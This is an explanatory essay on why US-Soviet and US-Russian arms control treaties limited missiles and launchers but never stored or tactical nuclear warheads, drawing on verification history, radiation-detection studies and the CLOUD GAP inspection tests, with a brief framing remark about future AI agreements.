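# Why arms control treaties never limited total warhead stockpiles or tactical nuclear weapons, and what that means for AI agreements

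## What the treaties counted and what they left out

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons by agreement from 1972 until 5 February 2026, when the last treaty expired. They capped missiles, submarines and bombers, and eventually the warheads their missiles carried. They never agreed to cap the warheads in their depots or the weapons meant for use at shorter ranges. The usual explanation is that nobody could have checked whether such a cap was being kept. That explanation also bears on artificial intelligence, because an agreement to limit advanced AI would have to cover things like trained models, which are files of numbers that their owners can copy and hide.

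### Warheads and the things that carry them

A warhead is the nuclear explosive device itself. A delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to a target, and a launcher is the silo, submarine tube or truck that fires a missile. Strategic weapons are nuclear weapons on long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which set the first limits, counted a land-based missile as strategic if it could fly the shortest distance between the two countries' mainlands, from the northeastern United States to the northwestern Soviet Union. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, put that distance at 5,500 kilometers. Non-strategic weapons, often called tactical, are those for shorter-range systems outside the strategic treaties. During the Cold War they included nuclear artillery shells, landmines, depth charges and torpedoes.

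A warhead also changes status over its life. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, traced the sequence in the *Nuclear Weapons* chapter of a 2005 study on monitoring nuclear arsenals. American warheads leave an assembly plant in Amarillo, Texas, and go to military storage. They become deployed when crews mount them on missiles or place them at air bases for nuclear-capable aircraft. Stored warheads serve as spares or as a reserve that could reinforce the deployed force. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the stockpile. Analysts separately count retired warheads, which are awaiting dismantlement. Moving a warhead from storage to deployment may take little more than a truck and a crane. A storage bunker can hold from a few warheads to two dozen.

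### What satellites could see

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. The Soviet Union refused because it regarded overflights as espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). *Arms control and satellites* (Dwayne Day, The Space Review, 2022) describes how satellites made permission unnecessary. The American CORONA program returned its first pictures in August 1960, on film dropped to Earth in a capsule. They showed buildings, submarines and aircraft, but few technical details. From 1963 a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, photographed selected sites in enough detail for analysts to work out such things as a missile's range.

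In 1968 American intelligence analysts said in a report that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. According to a CIA history, they trusted CORONA satellites to have photographed any that existed. Showing that there are no other silos takes more evidence than showing that there are at least a certain number, because it requires searching everywhere a silo could be. That search was feasible because silos are large and take a long time to dig.

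Richard Helms, who directed the CIA, called the photographic satellite the main means of verifying the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1969 the Nixon administration canceled a new one, HEXAGON, to save money, then reversed itself after officials showed that the American proposals at SALT relied on its wide-area photographs. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, was less confident in them than the diplomats were. One of its officers wrote that its representative in the verification group needed to "temper the optimism" about what its systems could do.

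Neither government discussed its satellites in public, so the 1972 agreement used a euphemism. Article V said that each side would check the other with its "national technical means of verification", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors, without entering the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal things from them, but neither had to change its existing construction or overhaul practices. The American delegation stated for the record that it was especially concerned with how the article applied to places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

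### Why a silo could stand in for a warhead

Satellites could not count warheads as they could missiles, launchers and aircraft. The 2005 National Academies study explains that governments thought warheads unsuitable for direct, verified control because they are "small, easily concealed, and cloaked in secrecy". Treaties counted missiles, launchers and aircraft as a proxy, meaning something visible that is counted in place of what the treaty is meant to limit.

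A proxy works if the other side can see it, if it is slow and expensive to build or hide, and if it has a known ratio to the thing of concern. Even an accurate count of launchers would be a poor measure of the threat if a state could build a hundred of them between satellite passes, or if each might carry one warhead or twenty.

Silos and submarines did well on both visibility and cost. The 1972 agreement could include launchers still under construction because construction was itself observable. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences" between bombers that counted and similar aircraft that did not, and these had to be checkable by national technical means. The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and the treaty gave it six months from entry into force to alter them so that they visibly could not do a bomber's job.

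The weak point was the number of warheads per missile. A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) looks much the same in its silo as a missile with one. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet buildup, notes that the 1972 agreement did not constrain such missiles at all and that SALT II limited them only moderately, while Soviet warhead numbers rose substantially. In 1969, American officials had considered a ban on testing MIRVs. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that reconnaissance satellites also released several objects that fell back to Earth, and that no observable feature (timing, weight, drag or propulsion) reliably distinguished them from warheads in a test. He could not define a ban that was both verifiable and harmless to the satellites. Verification was only one obstacle. The United States was developing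 MIRVs for its own missiles at the time, and another NRO officer argued that a ban would bind the United States, where Congress would never fund secret tests, but leave the Soviet Union free to carry them out.

Under SALT II, once either side had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it actually carried. The American reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), was that nobody could determine the number of warheads on a missile once it was in its silo, so the other side had to presume the largest number seen in tests. This made the count of warheads per missile depend on flight tests, which sensors could follow, partly by picking up the radio signals, or telemetry, that a missile sends to its engineers. According to the National Academies, the two sides agreed not to encrypt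 those signals, which the counting rule relied on.

START I, signed in 1991, attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and let inspectors check that number. Up to ten times a year, the inspecting side could choose a base and then a single missile there. The hosts removed the missile's shroud and covered each reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead during its descent through the atmosphere, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. The National Academies use a hypothetical case to show why ten inspections a year are enough. A state declares 500 missiles with four warheads each but secretly puts eight on 100 of them. Each randomly chosen missile has an 80 percent chance of being compliant, so the chance that ten inspections all miss the violation is about 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11 percent. Inspectors would therefore have roughly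 a nine in ten chance of detecting it in the first year. This calculation assumes that the state has no undeclared missiles. Satellites could support that assumption for silos and submarine tubes.

New START, signed in 2010, went further and counted the actual number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. But according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), it counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

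### The record from 1972 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service catalog and the Arms Control Association guide give the treaties' main terms. Although it was not a strategic treaty, the 1987 INF Treaty belongs in the list because it too covered missiles but not their warheads.

| Agreement | Status | What it counted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | In force from October 1972; both sides observed it past its five-year term | Launchers: 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet for land-based missiles; up to 710 and 950 on submarines | Bombers, cruise missiles, the number of warheads per missile, all stored and non-strategic warheads |
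| SALT II, 1979 | Never ratified | 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, with lower limits for multiple-warhead types | Any total for warheads; all stored and non-strategic warheads |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Lapsed August 2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 km, all of which had to go | The warheads from those missiles, which each side could keep and reuse |
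| START I, 1991 | In force 1994 to 2009 | 6,000 attributed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Some bomber weapons, so that 8,000 or 9,000 real ones could fit under the limit; stored and non-strategic warheads |
| START II, 1993 | Never in force | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads; no multiple-warhead missiles on land | Stored and non-strategic warheads |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | In force 2003 to 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 "strategic nuclear warheads", a term the text did not define | Delivery vehicles, verification, non-strategic weapons |
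| New START, 2010 | In force 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Most bomber weapons; every warhead after its removal from a launcher; non-strategic weapons |

Between SALT I and New START, the treaties moved from counting silos to counting the warheads on missiles, but they never counted those in storage. START I let each side store the warheads it removed or put them on other missiles. Even the Moscow Treaty, whose only limit was on warheads, had no verification provisions and no agreed definition of which warheads counted, so each government could apparently count in its own way.

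The later treaties mostly restricted the loading of warheads, which is reversible. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, estimated in *The Aftermath* (2026) that up to 800 American weapons were available for bombers as New START ended. Hundreds of them were stored at bomber bases, days or weeks from being usable on aircraft. The missile submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 warheads over many months. If the United States and Russia both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. The group thinks this is highly unlikely, since it would take money and crews that neither side can spare and would leave submarine commanders with fewer choices about how much to fire.

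Satellites and other remote sensors remained useful after the inspections ended. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 and stopped sending data, yet the US State Department, using national technical means alone, still judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it for a time. This fairly precise judgment about warheads on missiles drew on decades of watching the missiles.

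Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. The United States never formally replied. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept one, because it has about 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

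### Five responses to an item nobody can count

Negotiators who cannot count something can leave it out of the treaty, accept a promise about it, ban the whole class it belongs to, control an input needed to make it, or learn to inspect it directly.

Leaving something out of a treaty is the easiest choice and was the most common. The omission need not be permanent. SALT I placed no limit on long-range bombers, as a 1973 NATO paper pointed out, but SALT II included them. However, what is left out can come to matter more than what is limited. According to a declassified American paper on SALT verification in the NRO archive, the number of launchers was easier to monitor than the type of warhead on them, and the features that the agreements barred the parties from concealing were a declining share of those that affected strategic stability.

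Governments can make promises quickly, and those promises can cover things that inspectors couldn't check. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow each pledged to withdraw most types of non-strategic nuclear weapons from deployment. They exchanged no detailed data and agreed on no definitions, so when some observers later accused Russia of redeploying weapons and Russia denied it, the two sides had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

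When a treaty bans an entire class of weapons, a single sighting proves a violation. The INF Treaty did this, so neither side had to establish how many missiles of a permitted kind the other had.

Fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, is the most important input for warheads because none can be made without it. It is hard to produce, and the size of a state's stock roughly caps the number of weapons it could build. That makes it a good proxy for warheads, but stocks had already grown too large for it to be a tight one. The National Academies estimated in 2005 that the world held enough material outside weapons to make about 100,000 more, on top of the roughly 30,000 that already existed. A halt to production would have left that surplus in place.

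Direct inspection means going to the warhead itself. The same study concluded that the tools for inspecting declared warheads at declared sites either existed or needed only some further development. The tools were radiation measurements that match an object against a known warhead, seals that reveal tampering, and monitored gates at storage sites. Undeclared warheads were a much harder problem. The treaties went only a little way toward direct inspection. START I allowed radiation measurements when inspectors were unsure about an object on a missile, but their purpose was to show that the object was not a warhead. No treaty has required a state to prove that an object is a warhead.

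## Why warheads are hard to detect from afar and secret up close

An inspector can confirm a silo by sight, but a warhead sits inside a missile, a bomb casing or a crate. An inspector who may not open the container has to rely on the radiation that comes out of it. That radiation is usually too weak to reveal the weapon from a few dozen meters away, but up close it can be enough to show how the weapon is built.

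### What a warhead emits

Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, but only the neutrons and gamma rays (a more energetic form of X-rays) they emit can get through a weapon's casing and travel several meters. The amounts depend on the material's isotopes, which are variants of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Weapon-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, but about 6 percent of it is plutonium-240, whose atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* that a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium fewer than two.

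Real designs are secret, so these American and Soviet physicists worked with four invented ones. Each has a hollow core of either 4 kilograms of plutonium or 12 kilograms of uranium, surrounded by beryllium, a heavy-metal layer called a tamper, high explosive and an aluminum case. Each plutonium model emits about 400,000 neutrons a second from its surface, while the uranium model with a tungsten tamper emits 30.

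Gamma rays are often little help in detecting uranium warheads. Those from uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in a weapon, are so weak that a millimeter of lead stops most of them. A uranium warhead is easier to find if it contains other isotopes. With a tamper of depleted uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238, the same model warhead emits 100,000 more penetrating gamma rays a second than with a tungsten tamper. Fetter and colleagues included the tungsten version as a worst case. They doubted that either arsenal held such a warhead but accepted that a state could probably design one.

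### Why distance matters so much

Neutrons leave a warhead in all directions, so at r meters they have spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr² square meters. A source of S neutrons a second therefore sends S/(4πr²) of them through each square meter each second. For the plutonium models S is 400,000, which gives about 32,000 neutrons per square meter per second at 1 meter and 51 at 25 meters. Cosmic rays produce a natural background of about 50 at sea level, so the warhead only doubles the count at 25 meters and adds 6 percent at 100 meters.

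For a satellite 200 kilometers up, the same formula gives one neutron from the warhead per square meter every two weeks. A background as strong as the one at sea level would deliver about 60 million in that time. Even one neutron is an overestimate, because the air would absorb the warhead's neutrons long before they reached orbit.

Counting for longer extends the detection range only slowly. The signal grows in proportion to time, while random fluctuations in the background grow with the square root of time, so range grows only with the fourth root of time, and doubling it takes sixteen times as long. For plutonium, Fetter and colleagues put the range at 15 to 40 meters after a minute and 40 to 110 meters after an hour, depending on the detector. These are theoretical limits, since real backgrounds vary from place to place. For the uranium model with the tungsten tamper, they put the range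 at under a meter, even after an hour.

Inspectors can also beam neutrons or high-energy gamma rays at a warhead, making its fissile material split and release neutrons. This exposes uranium that otherwise emits almost nothing. But the beam weakens with the square of the distance, and so does the returning signal, so the signal that reaches the detector falls with the fourth power of the distance. The physicists expected portable equipment to detect the tungsten-and-uranium model from 6 to 10 meters away after a minute. Strong beams are also a hazard to people nearby.

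Warheads are easier to detect aboard satellites, since no air is in the way and nobody is standing in the beam, but the detector must still be close. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, proposed counting the neutrons that natural high-energy protons knock out of a thermonuclear weapon's uranium. A small inspecting satellite would have to stay about 4 kilometers away for a week. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, proposed using a gamma-ray beam so narrow that it loses little strength on the way to the target. Huber calculated that inspecting all 7,852 Starlink internet satellites within five years would take 69 inspecting satellites, each staying close to its targets.

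A state can also hide a warhead by shielding it. A blanket of lithium hydride 20 centimeters thick, weighing at least 300 kilograms, would hide the plutonium models from a hand-held detector held one meter away for a minute. That is too heavy for most deployed weapons, but Fetter and colleagues pointed out that a state could keep its warheads in shielded boxes or rooms during inspections. Customs screening has failed even when no state was trying to defeat it. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) recalls that ABC News journalists shipped 15 pounds of depleted uranium through the Port of New York in 2002. When shielded, depleted uranium looks much like bomb-grade uranium to a detector. Officers flagged the container as high-risk and screened it, but missed the uranium.

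### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy let American physicists put a detector on a launch tube holding a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organized the visit with Soviet scientists. The Soviet government said that limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea could be verified, and the US government disagreed.

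The Americans used a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray precisely enough to identify the isotope that emitted it. They placed it directly above the warhead, about 70 centimeters from the center of the missile. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 gamma rays a second there, 36 on the empty tube next to the missile and 11 on the deck about 30 meters away. In 24 minutes of counting, the Americans identified both uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

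Background radiation on the ship roughly doubled within 30 meters, so a simple rise in the radiation count would have revealed the warhead only from 2 to 5 meters away. Looking for radiation at the energies emitted by uranium and plutonium did not extend the range much, but it gave far better proof that the source was a warhead. The team estimated that ten minutes of counting would have been enough 4 meters above the tube. The limit for uranium was 1.5 meters to the side of the tube.

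Soviet scientists had more success detecting neutrons. A helicopter carrying 2.5 square meters of neutron counters flew slowly past the ship at about 30 meters, and another flew past at nearly 80. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (*The Black Sea Experiment*, 2009, a reprint of their 1990 report) divided the ship's length into ten zones and set a threshold for each that a count was unlikely to exceed by chance. On the near pass, the zone with the loaded launcher gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. On the far pass it gave 2.9 against 2.7, so the system was close to its limit. Each measurement of that zone took less than ten seconds. The group also said the system had found nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, including the aircraft carrier *America*.

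The conditions favored detection. The launcher was unshielded and stood in the open above the deck (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990, *The Black Sea Experiment*), and the Americans knew which tube to test. Even so, a third Soviet group sailed past with a different kind of gamma-ray detector and found nothing. No one tried to hide the warhead, and the Soviet helicopter team said it had not considered concealment. The American team calculated that a layer of tungsten inside the tube would have hidden the warhead, although inspectors could have found the tungsten by passing gamma rays through the tube.

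The Americans then tried to work out the warhead's design from their own data. They learned that Soviet weapons uranium had come partly from reactor fuel, and that little heavy metal lay outside the warhead's uranium. But many designs fitted the data, with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium and from 3 to 10 centimeters of explosive. Fetter and colleagues concluded that measurements like theirs could not reveal sensitive details, but they limited this conclusion to measurements taken at a few points for less than an hour. Government specialists had been more pessimistic 22 years earlier, after a test in which inspectors got much closer.

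### Forty real weapons and thirty-two fakes

In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Soviet diplomats answered that this was not disarmament, so in 1965 Washington offered to get the material by destroying weapons under inspection. Before anyone could accept the offer, American officials wanted to know what the inspectors would learn. The job of finding out went to Project CLOUD GAP, a joint Defense Department and Arms Control and Disarmament Agency program created in 1963 to test such ideas, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

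The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the final report on the test, designated FT-34. Twenty-six inspectors, all but one of them serving military officers, followed 72 objects through four plants that normally took old weapons apart, between June and October 1967. Forty were real bombs and missile warheads due for retirement. The other 32 were fakes of four kinds, all containing some fissile material. One kind was a practice bomb with a small ball of plutonium packed in foam. The planners expected the best kind, a modified warhead section from a Hawk air-defense missile, to pass every check.

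Teams of two or four inspectors worked at one of four access levels and had to judge whether each object presented as a warhead was real, a task now called authentication. Classification specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the weapons, recorded every secret that came into view. Afterwards a panel of weapons experts scored how valuable the information at each level would be to a foreign country. It also scored a fifth level, complete access to the disassembly, which the agency tried only on paper with teams from the weapons laboratories.

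| Access level | What inspectors could do | Classified items revealed | Correct calls, all objects | Fakes recognized | Worth of the information (experts' average score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weigh and measure the outside | 34 | 48% | 3% | 9 |
| 2 | Also look through open access doors and use a Geiger counter | 41 | 68% | 40% | 18 |
| 3 | Also take photographs and measure neutrons and gamma-ray energies | 60 | 75% | 53% | 27 |
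| 4 | Also study X-ray plates | 112 | 80% | 62% | 97 |
| 5 | Watch, measure and sample the whole disassembly | Not tried in the field | 100% (on paper) | 100% (on paper) | 445 |

The agency's summary gives the lowest and highest averages for correct calls as 49 and 81 percent, each a point above its detailed figures. The lowest is below the 56 percent an inspector would have scored by calling everything real, since 40 of the 72 objects were real. The rules told inspectors to call an object real unless they had a reason not to, and at the first level they had almost no evidence to use. They accepted 97 percent of the fakes. They also rejected 15 percent of the real weapons, and the agency attributed some of those rejections to guesswork.

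Adding X-rays exposed more secrets than any other step. They accounted for all 52 additional secrets revealed between the third and fourth levels, but raised the share of correct calls by only five percentage points. The totals include repeats, because inspectors could learn the same secret at more than one plant. Counting each secret once, inspectors learned 33 at the lowest level and 60 at the highest.

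Some of the leaks came from things nobody had thought of as sensitive. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of plutonium cores by examining empty shipping containers, which were unclassified. At one plant they picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material whose analysis revealed a secret. They could also work out the frequency of the radar that triggered one weapon by measuring the length of the antenna on its outside.

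The inspectors also had to check the plutonium and uranium from the weapons, and here the hosts fooled them almost every time. Plant technicians interfered with 187 of 504 sample operations, and the inspectors caught seven of these cases, most of them after an equipment fault or a technician's mistake. The technicians adjusted a measuring instrument by remote control, and in one analysis they swapped a chemical while the inspectors watched. A final team of three professional laboratory scientists caught nothing. The agency concluded that a host could make the uranium-235 content of a sample look up to 5 percent higher than it was. On a promised transfer of 60,000 kilograms, that could hide a shortfall of nearly 3,000 kilograms, enough for more than 200 cores like those in the physicists' uranium model. The agency recommended that inspectors use a laboratory under their own control.

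Weighing everything that went in and came out did not solve the problem. In the worst case, the two totals for one batch differed by 800 pounds. That was only about 3 percent of the batch's weight, but equal to 93 percent of the weight of the fissile material recovered from it.

To protect secrets, the agency recommended that the United States build a special facility, limit inspectors to a superficial look and allow them no radiation instruments. But it also said that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum *Project Cloud Gap Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), staff reported that even a portable Geiger counter had exposed "extremely sensitive" design information, particularly for some thermonuclear weapons. They saw no way to be certain that a weapon was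 real except to fire it, which they did not consider sensible.

FT-34 probably overstates how much a real inspection would have revealed. The agency deliberately did not try to hide anything, and both it and the AEC thought that a purpose-built facility could protect most of the secrets. Such a facility would not help inspectors recognize fakes, however. The AEC's staff had doubted from the start that the test was worth doing, because the government had already decided that it did not matter whether the weapons were real as long as the promised uranium and plutonium arrived. A limit on warheads themselves would require knowing that the weapons were real, since a state could otherwise hand over material from elsewhere and keep its weapons.

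### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is general. States could save money by agreeing not to arm, and each can show that it is complying by allowing inspections. But inspectors may learn things that would help their own state in a war, such as where a base is weak. A workable agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

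They set this out in a model in which one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is what the first state expects to gain by cheating. k is the cost of arming, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, W is what the state could expect from a conflict once armed, and V is what it would get if the agreement collapsed. The left side is what it risks losing. S is the value that both states save by avoiding an arms race or war, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. If τ is too small, the first state expects to gain more by cheating than it risks losing.

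Inspections make cheating easier to detect, so they can make an agreement work that would otherwise fail. They can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, which gives it a reason to break the agreement and use what it has learned. If the inspections needed to deter cheating shift the balance of power too far, no level of access will make an agreement work.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because, they argue, it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. They find the trade-off in virtually every Cold War negotiation,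 and most of the agreements from that era covered weapons each side could monitor without the other's help.

This fits the treaties' preference for silos and submarines. It also helps explain why the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no verification clause. Huber attributes this partly to the fact that inspecting satellites on the ground would have exposed secret reconnaissance satellites. For warheads, FT-34 shows that the trade-off between verification and secrecy can be steep, at least when nobody is trying to protect the design.

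Other scholars think states often fail to agree because they want different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that, without a consensus on what arms control is for, successful agreements have had to serve several purposes at once, including gaining military advantage. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points to a fading fear of catastrophe, which motivated negotiators during the Cold War.

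Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, and that domestic opponents of arms control are powerful mainly because the monitoring that states will accept is too weak to reassure them. The first answer is less convincing, because a state that expects to win an arms race may not believe its rival would concede the same advantage in a treaty. Poor verification and American weapons plans both stood in the way of the ban on multiple-warhead tests that Washington considered in 1969.

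Inspections can also cause political problems. According to Fetter and colleagues, the US Navy opposed inspections of its ships at the time of the *Slava* experiment partly because many foreign ports objected to nuclear weapons. Its policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that a ship carried them. Finding a warhead could therefore have caused the Navy trouble even if the inspector learned nothing about its design.

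Laboratories have since developed methods that try to ease this trade-off by confirming a warhead while hiding its design from the inspector. The trade-off also depends on who is inspecting. The FT-34 experts judged that X-ray plates would be more valuable to the Soviet Union than neutron and gamma-ray measurements, but that the reverse was true for a country without nuclear weapons.

The trade-off also depends on what the inspected state has to disclose. In 2005 the National Academies found no persuasive security reason for the five recognized nuclear powers to keep their total number of warheads secret. They also thought that disclosing storage sites to each other would add little risk for the United States and Russia, which had probably identified each other's sites already and had missiles at sea that an attacker could not find. If they were right, the trade-off is severe when inspectors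 examine a warhead but mild when a government says how many it has. The trade-off would then explain why the two countries kept inspectors away from their warheads, but not why no treaty required them to exchange totals.

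## Why launchers cannot stand in for short-range weapons

Counting launchers can replace counting warheads only if a launcher shows roughly how many warheads go with it. A silo usually does, because its missile has only a nuclear role and already carries its warheads. But most short-range weapons use launchers that also have conventional roles, and their nuclear warheads are not kept on them.

### What a short-range launcher reveals

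Most launchers for non-strategic weapons are dual-capable, meaning they can deliver either nuclear or conventional warheads. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) classify nearly all of Russia's as dual-capable and warn that assigning a warhead to each would probably exaggerate the arsenal. The Iskander, a truck-launched ballistic missile, is a typical example. Russia has fired it with conventional warheads throughout its war in Ukraine, and the same trucks could launch it with nuclear ones. The American non-strategic weapons in Europe are B61 bombs, which *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022) puts at about 100, and the fighter-bombers that would drop them also fly non-nuclear missions.

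Russia is also thought to store its non-strategic warheads away from their launchers, in central depots. A separate directorate of the Defense Ministry is in charge of them. Its silo and submarine missiles, by contrast, carry their warheads and can launch within minutes. In December 2024 President Putin spoke of keeping non-strategic forces on constant alert, but it is unclear whether he meant launchers or warheads. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that crews normally fit warheads to the launchers. Inspecting every Iskander truck in Russia would therefore reveal almost nothing about how many nuclear warheads exist for them.

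Reloading makes launcher counts even less useful for short-range weapons. In a nuclear war, a silo would probably fire once, but a truck can drive off and take on another missile, and an aircraft can land and collect another bomb. The number of nuclear shots therefore depends on how many weapons are in storage. Some weapons never had a launcher of their own. Nuclear artillery shells were fired from guns that also fired ordinary shells, and nuclear landmines needed no launcher.

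Launcher counts were already a poor measure of warheads for heavy bombers under the strategic treaties. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, so Russia's 58 or so counted as about 58 warheads, while analysts think there are about 200 nuclear weapons at their bases.

### Two hundred launchers

Suppose one country can see that another has exactly 200 dual-capable missile trucks. The number of warheads that go with them is

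warheads = 200 × f × w

where f is the share of the trucks with a nuclear role and w is the number of warheads set aside for each of those trucks, reloads included.

| Share of trucks with a nuclear role | 1 warhead each | 2 warheads each | 3 warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Half | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| All | 200 | 400 | 600 |

Even with a perfect count of trucks, the number of warheads could be anywhere from 0 to 600. Better satellites would not narrow that range, because f and w are not properties of the truck.

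Negotiators could agree on a counting rule, as SALT II did for multiple-warhead missiles. That rule was tolerable because those missiles carried only nuclear warheads, whereas armies also need short-range launchers for conventional war. Suppose a country has 200 launch trucks and 50 nuclear warheads. If each truck counted as three warheads, the country's official total would be 600, and it would have to scrap trucks its army needs to get under a limit. If each truck counted as one, a country with the same 200 trucks could hold 600 warheads while only 200 counted toward the limit.

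Outward signs such as guarded bunkers and special training can point to a nuclear role, but they reveal little about the number of weapons. In Belarus, American intelligence has reported new nuclear-capable missile and aircraft units, work on a storage site, and training for local crews. The only public figure for the weapons comes from President Lukashenko, who said in April 2024 that Russia had sent "several dozen", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Two years later, Kristensen and colleagues thought the storage site was only nearing completion. They also raised their estimate of Russia's non-strategic warheads by about 300 in 2026, although nobody had found 300 more launchers. They did so largely because the US military had published its own figure for the arsenal.

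### Where "non-strategic" begins

Before counting short-range weapons, negotiators would have to agree on which weapons qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2021) reviews the possible tests for this and finds exceptions to all of them.

Range does not reliably separate strategic weapons from non-strategic ones. Some early Soviet submarine missiles could fly only about 500 miles, but the submarines patrolled close enough to the American coast to hit strategic targets. The United States considered its intermediate-range missiles in Europe non-strategic, although they could reach important targets deep in the Soviet Union. Heavy bombers are strategic by any treaty's definition, but they could also carry nuclear anti-ship weapons for a battle at sea.

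Explosive power, or yield, once separated strategic from non-strategic warheads fairly well, since strategic warheads tended to be more powerful. But as missiles and bombs became more accurate, they could do the same damage with a smaller yield. Since late 2019 the US Navy has had a low-yield warhead on some of its long-range submarine missiles. A test based on yield would classify it as non-strategic, but New START counted it as strategic. It is also impossible to judge a warhead's yield by looking at the missile.

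A definition by mission classifies a weapon by its purpose. The Pentagon's dictionary describes a strategic strike as one meant to wear down an enemy's capacity and will to make war, and a tactical one as support for a limited military operation. But planners can change a missile's mission from one day to the next by giving it a new target. In 2018 the US defense secretary, James Mattis, rejected the distinction, telling Congress that any use of a nuclear weapon would be strategic.

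The remaining option is to define non-strategic weapons by exclusion, as whatever the strategic treaties did not cover. Most analysts use this definition, and it works well enough for describing the past. It does not help someone drafting a new treaty, because it defines the weapons by the absence of the limit the treaty is supposed to create. Taken literally, it also makes every weapon non-strategic now that New START has expired.

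The Soviet objection was that American weapons in Europe were strategic because they could reach Soviet territory, whereas Soviet weapons of the same range could not reach the United States. The 1972 agreement measured range from mainland to mainland, which left out the American weapons in Europe. The Soviet Union raised the issue again in the talks on intermediate-range missiles that began in 1981. It proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft on each side, counting British and French forces toward the Western total, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The United States would discuss only American and Soviet weapons. More recently, Russia has insisted that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from Europe before any talks on non-strategic weapons start.

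These disputes over definitions matter because the two arsenals do different jobs, and any definition would take away weapons that one side thinks it needs. NATO relied on non-strategic weapons during the Cold War to make up for weaker conventional forces, Russia has done the same since, and neither tried to match the other's numbers. An equal ceiling would therefore cut deeply into Russia's arsenal and barely reduce the American one. Russia also has many more types of weapon that the two sides could dispute, for ships, naval aircraft and ground forces, and some of them are in the east, where the likely opponent is China.

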